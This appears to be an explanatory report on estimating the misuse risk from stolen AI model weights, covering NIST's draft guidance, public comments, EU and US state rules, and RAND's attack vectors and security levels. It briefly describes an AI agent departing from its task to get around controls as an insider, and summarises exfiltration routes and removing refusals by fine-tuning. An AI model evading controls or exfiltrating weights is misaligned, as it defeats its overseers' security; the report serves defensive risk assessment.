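# Estimating the misuse risk from stolen AI model weights, and when to revisit the estimate

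## What a thief gains by taking a model's weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, with or without the developer's consent. Developers of the most capable models therefore guard their weights, and some try to estimate in advance how much harm a thief could do. NIST, the US standards agency, asks for such an estimate in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). "Model theft" means copying the weights, or the information needed to recreate the model, without the developer's permission.

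### What weights are and where they sit

A language model predicts the next fragment of text by turning the text so far into numbers and multiplying them through a long series of large grids, called weights. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them until the predictions are good, and the developer then saves them as a set of files. Training is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model would take computing power, data and know-how comparable to the developer's, all of which a thief can skip by copying the files.

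Most copies of a model's weights are in data centres, on machines full of AI chips. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI systems, said in the talk *Security* that a few are on researchers' own workstations and laptops, and expected developers to scale this practice back. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: the cluster that trains the model, the research environment where staff experiment on it, the servers that run it for internal use, the servers that answer customers over the internet, and machines that belong to another organisation.

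Outside organisations do hold copies of model weights. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which sits on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. According to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted by van der Weij, an OpenAI representative had carried the weights there that May in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort.

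As the briefcases show, a frontier model is not too big to steal. Its weights do run to terabytes, which RAND counts in the defender's favour because a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password list. But *Securing AI Model Weights* also deals with many routes besides the network, and a person who can reach the hardware may not need the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that customers expect to make an enormous number of requests a day, and a slow leak over the network can hide among the replies.

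The size of the model may also do less to prevent theft than it appears to. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the files by a factor of 16 to 100, which would cut the copying time from months to days. The lower figure comes from tests of a small model's performance. The evidence for much higher compression of large models is weaker, because it is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on tests of how well the repaired model works.

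### What changes when someone else holds them

Ordinary customers don't have access to the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where several safeguards help prevent harmful answers. Filters check requests and responses, and the model is trained to decline certain requests. The developer also keeps logs, checks them for signs of misuse, limits how much each account can do, and closes accounts that break the rules. When somebody finds a way around these measures, the developer can change the system for everyone that same day.

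A thief escapes the filters immediately, because they are separate programs that run alongside the model and whoever operates the model decides whether to switch them on. OpenAI left them off when it tested two models' hacking abilities, according to Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026).

Refusals, by contrast, are part of the weights, so the thief receives them with everything else. But the thief can then fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a comparatively small set of examples, and Thiergart warns that this can strip out the developer's safety training. Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with the original training run. To restore a compressed model to working order, Brown and colleagues trained it on about 0.01 percent as much data as its developer had used. They were recovering abilities, so the figure does not measure how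 much data it takes to remove refusals, but both tasks use the same kind of training.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor and control how the model is used. It has no logs of what a stolen copy produces, no account to close and no way to limit the number of requests. Developers learn about misuse largely by watching their own service, so the harm from a stolen copy is harder to estimate later. If a safety team discovers after the theft that the model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous, it can restrict the version on its own servers but not the stolen copy.

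The developer also can't undo the theft by recovering the files, because a thief who returned one copy could keep another, sell it or post it online. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Brown and colleagues propose hiding a forensic watermark in the weights, which could help investigators establish where a suspicious model came from but would not disable it.

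According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs two things. One is the model's architecture, the arrangement of the grids. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a capable thief might infer it from them. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. That estimate assumes access to suitable hardware, and a model measured in terabytes will not run on an ordinary laptop. Still, renting or buying machines is a far smaller obstacle than training a frontier model. The thief also doesn't get the developer's later models, so the advantage shrinks as better models appear.

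How much a thief gains depends on how well the model's safeguards worked before the theft. NIST describes safeguards as often brittle, meaning that a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when the user rewords it. Where that is true, a malicious customer can already get much of what a thief would get, and theft adds less. Better safeguards make misuse harder for customers and so increase the relative value of a stolen copy, which is why safeguards and security have to improve together.

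### What does not count as theft

NIST distinguishes unauthorized access, in which someone with no right to reach the model breaks in, from unauthorized use, in which someone with a legitimate account misuses the model, for example by using deceptive prompts to bypass its refusals. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware this way is committing unauthorized use. The weights have not been stolen, and the developer can still see the conversation and close the account.

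When a developer publishes a model's weights, it becomes an open-weight model, and its users are as free from filters and bans as a thief would be. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises this concern in its headline. A developer can test a model before publishing it and hold it back if the results are alarming, but theft takes that choice away. RAND notes that once the weights are public, guarding any particular copy has no value.

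Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. It copies some abilities without taking the weights, and Brown and colleagues observe that the imitation typically performs significantly worse than the original. Newspapers often call distillation theft, and in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms were distilling models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The technical literature doesn't fully separate the two either, as RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of ways to attack a model. For a risk estimate it makes sense to treat them separately, because the defences differ (limits on accounts against distillation, control of files and machines against theft) and so does the quality of what the attacker gets.

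A leak of training methods is harder to classify. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compare what each kind of loss gives an adversary. Stolen weights provide "immediate, deployable capability" that requires no further research. A stolen training technique can't be run, but it can improve every model the adversary trains afterward, if the adversary has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Techniques are also much harder to protect, because a researcher can pass on an idea in a short conversation, while weights are files in known places. A complete recipe for a specific model would fall under the wider definition of model theft given above, as information needed to recreate the model, but a single technique overheard at a conference would not.

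### Risk and the terms that go with it

Misuse risk combines the likelihood that someone will do deliberate harm with a model and the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose a householder keeps a long ladder in a locked shed, and estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year that a burglar will break into the shed, climb the ladder to a bedroom window and take £5,000 worth of jewellery. The expected loss is £50 a year. Expected loss is useful for comparing precautions, but it is the same for a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing £50 million, and hardly anyone would feel the same about both risks.

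The burglar story is already a threat profile, which describes who might do the harm, what they would use and what damage would result. NIST asks developers to list these profiles before training a model and to set out, for each one, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete and how much the model would help with each task. The same ability can appear in several profiles. A criminal gang might use a model that finds software flaws to extort ransoms, while a government might use it to steal another country's secrets. NIST treats these as separate cases because the people, motives and consequences are different.

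A capability of concern is something a model can do that could help cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A model with no such capabilities poses little misuse risk even if a thief steals it, although its owner would still suffer a commercial loss.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what the same people could do with other available tools. NIST tells developers to measure against a baseline that includes existing models and other digital tools, and also to consider barriers that remain whatever software the attacker has, such as the difficulty of obtaining physical materials. Because the available tools change, the same stolen model could add a lot of risk in the month it was finished and much less a year later, once others had published something equally capable.

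Risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation has decided to accept. Our householder might accept an expected loss of £50 a year but not £500. If a rise in local burglaries pushed the expected loss too high, they would have to fit a stronger lock or do without the ladder. NIST notes that this limit may reflect legal and regulatory duties as well as the organisation's own preferences.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

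Whether security is good enough to protect a model's weights depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), which grade attacks by the people, time and money behind them, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes and levels.

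| Attacker class | Rough size of the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professionals trying their luck | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
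| OC4: leading state-backed groups on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: the top states' highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The classes grade operations rather than organisations. A half-hearted, untargeted attempt by a skilled hacking group counts as OC2, and an intelligence agency can mount both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND puts disgruntled researchers and ransomware gangs together in OC3, though they have little in common, because defending against either takes a similar investment.

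RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" able to hold off their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Work on specifying that level continues, and the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. A security level describes only the protection around the weights, not how dangerous the model is, and RAND does not say which level any given model needs.

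## What government guidance and law ask for

The most complete official request for an estimate of theft risk comes from the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, in its guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The institute published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025. Only the 2024 draft has a separate practice on comparing the risk from theft with the developer's risk tolerance. Both drafts are voluntary. Rules in the European Union, California and New York have more force and also cover the security of model weights, but none requires a developer to assign a probability to theft.

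### The 2024 draft

NIST divides managing misuse risk into seven objectives, and Objective 3 deals with theft. Its central instruction is to build a model that "relies on confidentiality" only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. A model relies on confidentiality if it would be dangerous in the wrong hands and the developer's main protection is keeping the weights secret. NIST lists practices for each objective and, for each practice, documents that the developer could show to the public or to selected outsiders. Developers may use other practices if they document them equally well and explain why those practices work at least as well.

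The draft's definition of model theft covers copying the weights or the information needed to recreate the model. It also covers breaking through security to use the model, so by this definition an intruder who runs it on the developer's own servers commits theft even without copying any files.

Practice 3.1 is to assess the risk of theft from each relevant actor, given that actor's resources, motivation, tactics and sophistication. NIST cites RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* but does not require developers to use RAND's attacker classes. Developers should consider how well they follow established cybersecurity practice, and whether someone who helps build or run the model might turn malicious or work with an outside attacker. NIST also suggests hiring red teams and penetration testers to find out how hard the company's systems are to break into. The document that goes with this practice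 summarizes this evidence, including any test results.

Under Practice 3.2, the developer uses that assessment before developing a model with greater capabilities of concern. It combines its estimate of those capabilities with an estimate of the probability of theft, and compares the result with its risk tolerance. If the risk is too high, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is within that tolerance.

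Suppose a company plans a model it expects to be much better than its current one at finding exploitable software flaws. Under Objective 1, it should already have written threat profiles for, say, a ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence agency, and estimated how much the model would help each. Under Objective 2, it should have set a limit for each profile. Under Practice 3.1, it then judges how likely each actor is to obtain the weights. The agency is more capable of stealing them, but it may already have excellent hackers and gain little from the model. The gang might gain a great deal but have much less chance of stealing the weights. The company needs to consider both the likelihood of theft and how much the model would help for each actor before it can tell whether either profile exceeds its limit.

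NIST does not explain how to combine the estimates (a later section works through this with numbers) or what period the probability of theft should cover. A 5 percent chance of theft per year is a very different risk from a 5 percent chance over the model's whole life, so two developers could follow the practice and produce figures that aren't comparable.

Under the same practice, developers should revisit the estimate periodically, and also before any development decision that may significantly increase capabilities of concern. NIST sets no interval. Developers should keep the risk assessments themselves, whether made on a schedule or ahead of a major decision. A reader with access to the full set could see when the developer last revisited the estimate and whether it had changed.

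Practice 3.3 is to maintain enough security to prevent theft, and to increase it in proportion to the misuse risk. NIST recommends measures specific to AI, such as controls that stop large amounts of data from leaving the network and defences against extraction attacks, in which an outsider reconstructs parts of a model from its answers. It also recommends limiting how many employees can access the weights. A developer that found the theft risk unacceptable should reassess it with the new security in place before going ahead. The documentation for this practice is a summary of the security measures.

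When developers test a finished model, NIST also wants them to assess what someone could achieve with the weights and the ability to connect the model to other tools. A test of the public version, with its refusals and filters working, would not measure this. In an appendix on safeguards, the draft says it may be appropriate not to develop the model at all if nothing else is sufficient given the risk of theft.

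### The public comments

Several organisations welcomed the draft's attention to theft. In *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, Titus and Langevin (2024) praised the instruction to revisit estimates periodically and the firm position that developers should not build models that depend on secrecy until they have dealt with theft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, was "especially excited" about the guidance on preventing theft. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted more detail on theft and proposed several changes to Objective 3, according to the summary of its response to the draft.

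Many of the criticisms were about whether anyone could produce the numbers. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), in comments for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), pointed out that NIST gives no guidance on how to make risk estimates, including whether they should be numerical or verbal, who should make them, and how to combine several people's judgements. MIRI doubted that missing guidance was the only problem. It thought the uncertainty about what models can do and how people might misuse them was so large that the measurements may not usefully inform action, and that this could remain true for the foreseeable future.

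SIIA (2024), a software trade association with nearly 400 member companies, had much the same doubt but drew a different conclusion. It asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance exists. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, argued that NIST should recommend research into safety protocols instead of assuming developers could apply protocols that don't exist yet. MIRI, by contrast, thought that uncertainty often calls for more caution, and that developers may need to withhold a powerful model from wide release if they can't tell how capable it is.

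Both sides accept that the estimates are poor, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences. If a developer may proceed until somebody measures the danger reliably, the public bears the risk in the meantime. If the developer has to wait, it loses time and money on a model that may turn out to be harmless. The 2024 draft is closer to requiring developers to wait, at least for theft, because it makes development conditional on adequate protection.

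GovAI also found that the draft uses "risk threshold" inconsistently. In Practice 3.2, NIST applies the term to the risk of theft, which GovAI calls a risk factor, but elsewhere it means a limit on harm. The distinction matters because a limit on the probability of theft alone would apply equally to a harmless model and a very dangerous one.

GovAI recommended basing the decision itself less on risk estimates and more on capability thresholds, which are rules that require a certain level of protection if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Developers can check these more reliably than they can calculate a probability of harm. GovAI would still use risk estimates to decide where to set the thresholds, and as one input among several to the final decision. For theft, developers would ask whether security matches the model's abilities, and the probability of a break-in would affect the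 answer mainly through the choice of security level.

MIRI still wanted numerical limits, such as a commitment not to deploy a model in a way that creates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. It conceded that nobody has a good method for establishing whether a model has crossed such a line, so for the most severe risks it also wanted an independently assessed argument that the model is safe. It objected to developers setting their own limits and thought qualified third parties should ideally set or approve them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society made a milder request for clearer guidance on how to arrive at a reasonable risk tolerance and more openness about how developers do it (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* also called for more specific recommendations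 on threat profiles and risk thresholds.

Titus and Langevin noticed that NIST's wording about halting development was inconsistent. Under Practice 3.2, the developer should "adjust or halt" development, but under the planning practice in Objective 2, it should only plan to "adjust" its strategy. They asked NIST to use the stronger wording throughout and to add criteria for deciding when a risk is "adequately managed". Without such criteria, a developer that wants to continue can declare its own security adequate.

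Supporters of open-weight models objected to the premise of Objective 3. Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, argued that the objective assumes the weights are a closely guarded secret, so publishing them looks like a failure. He also counted nine of the draft's 14 example safeguards as fully incompatible with open models. The first objection is less serious than it sounds because NIST called for theft prevention only where it is necessary to manage misuse risk, so the objective concerns an open developer only until it publishes the weights.

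GovAI's comment proposed that NIST mention physical security alongside cybersecurity and protection against insiders. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, argued that a model's biases can make it more vulnerable to theft because attackers can use them to reconstruct it. SIIA warned that publishing the documentation could help attackers, since it would describe misuse risks and how a company manages them in detail. That concern applies especially to a summary of penetration tests.

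### The 2025 draft

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the January 2025 draft, credits feedback from more than 70 experts. The main changes it lists include a stronger emphasis on marginal risk and better provision for open models, both of which the AI Alliance had requested. The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

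In NIST's 2025 draft, Objective 3 became "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". "Unauthorized access" keeps almost all of the old definition of theft, so the new term changes little. The addition of "(if necessary)" matters more. Under the 2024 draft, developers began by assessing how likely each actor was to steal the model. Under the 2025 draft, they first determine whether unauthorized access would create or significantly increase misuse risk, and estimate that risk only if it would. A company whose model is no more dangerous than those anyone can already download could stop after that first step.

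That follows from marginal risk, which now defines the scope of the whole document. It is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends heavily on the first judgement being right. A developer that underestimates its model's abilities will conclude that theft hardly matters and never reach the step where it examines its own security.

In the 2025 draft, NIST removed the 2024 draft's practice of comparing predicted risk with risk tolerance before development, and its sentence about periodically revisiting estimates of misuse risk from theft. NIST also removed the recommendation to set a risk threshold for each threat profile. It now advises developers to match the capabilities they expect with suitable protections, and to consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". This is close to the capability thresholds that GovAI had proposed. NIST also softened the appendix on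 safeguards, which now mentions delaying a model's development instead of not developing it at all.

Some of the old practice remains under the heading of security. A developer should still build a model that relies on confidentiality only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access. It should reassess that risk as it puts security measures in place and, if it learns that the risk has risen, adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. The developer still has to judge whether protection is sufficient, but the theft practices no longer include a limit to use in that judgment.

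NIST's general instructions on risk assessment also ask developers to revise their assessments as they learn about the real-world effects of similar models, and whenever changes in the wider world make people more or less vulnerable. For example, if hospitals fixed a large class of software flaws, a stolen hacking model would do less damage and the estimate should fall. NIST also asks developers to compare their past predictions with what happened with similar models, where they have the information. MIRI had asked for something similar, a running record of capability predictions and their accuracy.

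The 2025 draft still calls for a new assessment of a new and more capable model, because Objective 1 applies before the developer trains it. The lack of a periodic review matters more for models that already exist. A company required to review its assessment periodically might discover that attackers had become more skilled, or that more contractors had gained access to its servers. Under the 2025 wording, the company reconsiders when it changes its own security or learns of a greater danger, and it can easily miss such gradual changes if nobody has a reason to look for them.

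In other respects, the 2025 draft is more practical. It names two NIST publications, Special Publication 800-53 (a catalogue of security controls) and the Secure Software Development Framework, as benchmarks for judging the probability of unauthorized access. It recommends two-party control, under which no employee can reach the weights alone. It also gives cloud companies a role in protecting the weights they host and adds physical security to the developer's plans. Where the details are sensitive, a developer may show its documents only to national security authorities, which partly addresses SIIA's concern about a roadmap for attackers.

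CDT called the new draft a marked improvement, mainly for reasons unrelated to theft. The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, supported the advice on insider threats in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) and proposed that NIST treat the AI model itself as a possible insider. A company may give an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, legitimate permissions inside its systems. If the agent departs from its assigned task, it could get around controls designed for people, perhaps together with other agents. The institute called this an underdeveloped area of research, but it matters to any estimate of theft because a developer that counts only its human employees will undercount the insiders.

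### What became of the guidance

NIST took comments on the 2025 draft until 15 March that year and does not appear to have issued a final version. Digital Policy Alert, a global regulation tracker, lists the two consultations. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that described the guide as still an active initiative as of August 2025.

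The draft had lost much of its political support by then. NIST had written it in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's, and draft guidance on running automated benchmarks. Neither covers how developers should assess the theft of their own weights.

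Its work on security has moved towards AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts over 80 substantive responses to a NIST request for information on the subject in March 2026. The request concentrated on attacks such as hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, or tampering with a model's training data. It also covered models that nobody has tampered with but whose misaligned behaviour undermines confidentiality. Such a model resembles the insider that the Institute for Security and Technology had in mind.

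The official American advice on estimating theft risk therefore consists of two unfinished drafts, and the older one is more specific about when to make the comparison. Voluntary advice can later gain legal force. SIIA warned NIST in 2024 that lawmakers had started to write NIST's guidance into statutes, citing Colorado's AI law.

### Rules on securing weights and assessing theft

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to give those models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter sets out how a company can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act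 by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

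Signatories to the European code must define a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. The goal must also take account of how capable the company's models are now and are likely to become. Companies must also keep a register of the devices and places that hold unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them, and screen the people who could reach them. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

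A model is exempt from the security commitment if an open-weight model with superior capabilities is already available. This rule is a fairly crude test of marginal risk. Developers don't have to argue about how much harm a theft would add, but two models with similar general abilities may differ in the exact skill a particular criminal needs.

California law requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The developer must then follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't specify which kinds of attackers developers must defend against, so a developer with modest security could comply if it describes that security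 accurately.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter text in June 2025, which required protections that reduced the risk of unauthorized access even by sophisticated actors. Like California's, the amended act relies on a framework that the developer writes and publishes.

The European code's approach to assessing theft is the closest to that of NIST's 2024 draft. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, in numbers or words, and use criteria set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. The security commitment applies the same test to theft. Protection is adequate when it keeps the risks from theft and unauthorized access acceptable. A company could meet this requirement without stating how likely a theft is, for instance by arguing that its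 defences would stop every attacker covered by its security goal.

California law requires developers to explain how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Theft from storage arguably falls within this definition, but the law does not specifically require developers to assess it.

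### Reporting a theft and reviewing the assessment

The three sets of rules differ most in what a developer must do after its model weights are stolen. Under the European code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right, and the code gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example. California's law treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Under that provision, a developer would have no duty to tell the state that a foreign government had stolen its best model if nobody had yet been harmed.

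That is a serious gap for anyone estimating theft risk. Stolen weights may cause harm months after the theft, and nobody may ever trace that harm to the model. If developers report only thefts that visibly hurt someone, the public record will contain too few cases to show how often thefts happen. New York's original bill would have covered a theft that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act closely follows California's definitions, so it probably doesn't require developers to report a theft without injury either.

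| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, then updates at least every four weeks until it is resolved | Safety framework at least every 12 months; report on the company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Framework at least once a year; summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
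| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Framework at least once a year |

The intervals in the last column apply to different kinds of document. An annual review of a framework checks the company's rules, such as which abilities call for stronger security, and need not reassess how likely theft has become. Europe's six-monthly report is closer to a new estimate, because it covers a particular model's risks and the company's reasons for finding them acceptable. A company can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for an unchanged model makes sense for many risks but is poorly suited to theft, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same.

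California's quarterly summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. This includes unreleased models, which may be the most valuable targets for a thief. A developer might discuss theft in these summaries but is not clearly required to.

Events can also bring a review forward. A signatory to the European code must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in what the model can do, a serious incident, and a near miss involving the same model or a similar one, so a break-in at one company could oblige a competitor to update its own report. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks early if they have reason to think the framework, or their adherence to it, has become inadequate.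 In California, developers choose their own triggers. They must state in their frameworks what would cause an update, and must publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

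## Estimating the chance that weights are stolen

NIST asks developers for a probability of theft but doesn't tell them how to estimate it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the most detailed starting point. It lists 38 ways of getting at weights, rates how feasible each is for each of the five attacker classes, and describes what a developer must do to reach each security level. To turn its feasibility ratings into a probability of theft, a developer also has to judge who wants the model, how often they will try, and how its own defences compare with those of the company RAND assumed.

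### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND defines an attack vector as a way of getting closer to the weights. It compiled its list of vectors from published sources and from suggestions by the 32 experts it interviewed, who included government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and two insider-threat specialists. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of successful use against a real system. It also included vectors that several experts said they knew from unpublished cases, and some newer ones, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work.

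| Category | Vectors | What it covers | Agreement among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, both known and newly found | Fairly close |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtaining logins, or widening the access a login gives | Fairly close |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in the systems that check who may enter | Fairly close |
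| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes, less secure copies, weaker ways in | Fairly close |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; reconstructing or imitating a model from its answers | Agreed that feasibility is very uncertain |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping, reading signals that equipment gives off | Wide disagreement |
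| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover | Wide disagreement |
| Supply chain | 3 | The developer's suppliers, their products and their staff | Wide disagreement |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting an employee | Wide disagreement |

Only 15 of the 38 attack vectors are in the four categories of ordinary digital security. RAND warns that money spent on one category doesn't make up for gaps in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. The AI-specific vectors include distillation, which an estimate of theft should leave out.

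RAND asked the experts to score feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high), invited corrections to the draft scores, and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or judgements in words, so the published scores are only approximate averages. RAND set aside an expert's view if the evidence directly contradicted it, for example if the expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

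A score roughly measures the chance that a single operation by that class of attacker could carry out the attack. The experts had to assume that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. They also had to consider whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk, and to picture the most capable member of the class.

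All of this makes the scores hard to convert into an annual chance of theft. A 5 for stealing passwords would mean this step is easy against a lightly defended company. A frontier developer should be a harder target, and someone with a password may still have much more to do to reach the weights. On the other hand, a score covers one operation, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success is higher if there are many operations.

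The scores are also least reliable for states, the attackers who matter most. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They differed particularly on side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's physical behaviour) and on large stockpiles of zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about). A middling score for a state could be the average of experts who think an attack is routine and experts who think it is nearly impossible.

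### What each security level requires

RAND used the scores to decide which protections belong at each level. It assigned each measure against a vector to the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. For eight vectors, every attacker class up to crime syndicates scores 1 and states score higher, so measures against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, because some measures work only in combination and some are needed regardless of the vector.

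The levels are cumulative. A company can largely reach SL1 by using a good cloud provider and standard precautions such as multi-factor login. SL2 adds thorough application of industry practice, outside security reviews, and a rule that weights stay on servers, never on laptops. SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 addresses insider risk by cutting the number of people with access and making authorized staff work through software that limits copying.

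At SL4, the developer isolates the storage that holds the weights and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave it. The developer also uses confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. At SL5, the developer completely disconnects the weights from the outside world, except for those in production use, and provides protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret material. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

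RAND offers these lists as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker and others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top state's highest-priority operations. Two developers with identical defences could therefore consult different experts, and one could put a determined state's chance of success near zero while the other put it near certainty.

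### From ratings to a likelihood

A developer can start by estimating, for each kind of attacker, how many serious attempts to expect in a year and how likely each attempt is to succeed. The table gives these estimates for the company in the previous section that was planning a model good at finding software flaws. All the numbers are invented.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
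|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence agency | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Ransomware gangs | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Employees with access to the weights | 40 people | 0.05% per person per year | 2% |

The company's 5 percent estimate for the agency is the product of three guesses. The company gives the agency a 50 percent chance of breaking into the network, a 20 percent chance of getting from there to the weights, and then a 50 percent chance of copying them out before being stopped. RAND's scores can inform the first two guesses, once adjusted for defences better than SL1. If the three attackers act independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is about 12 percent.

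The number of attempts depends mainly on what the model can do. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that US officials have said OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. An intelligence agency would want that far more than a slightly better office assistant. The attacker may also prefer an unreleased version. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, points out that developers keep internal variants, including some without safeguards and some deliberately trained to behave badly for research. A developer that estimates the risk only for its public model could miss a more attractive target on a less protected server.

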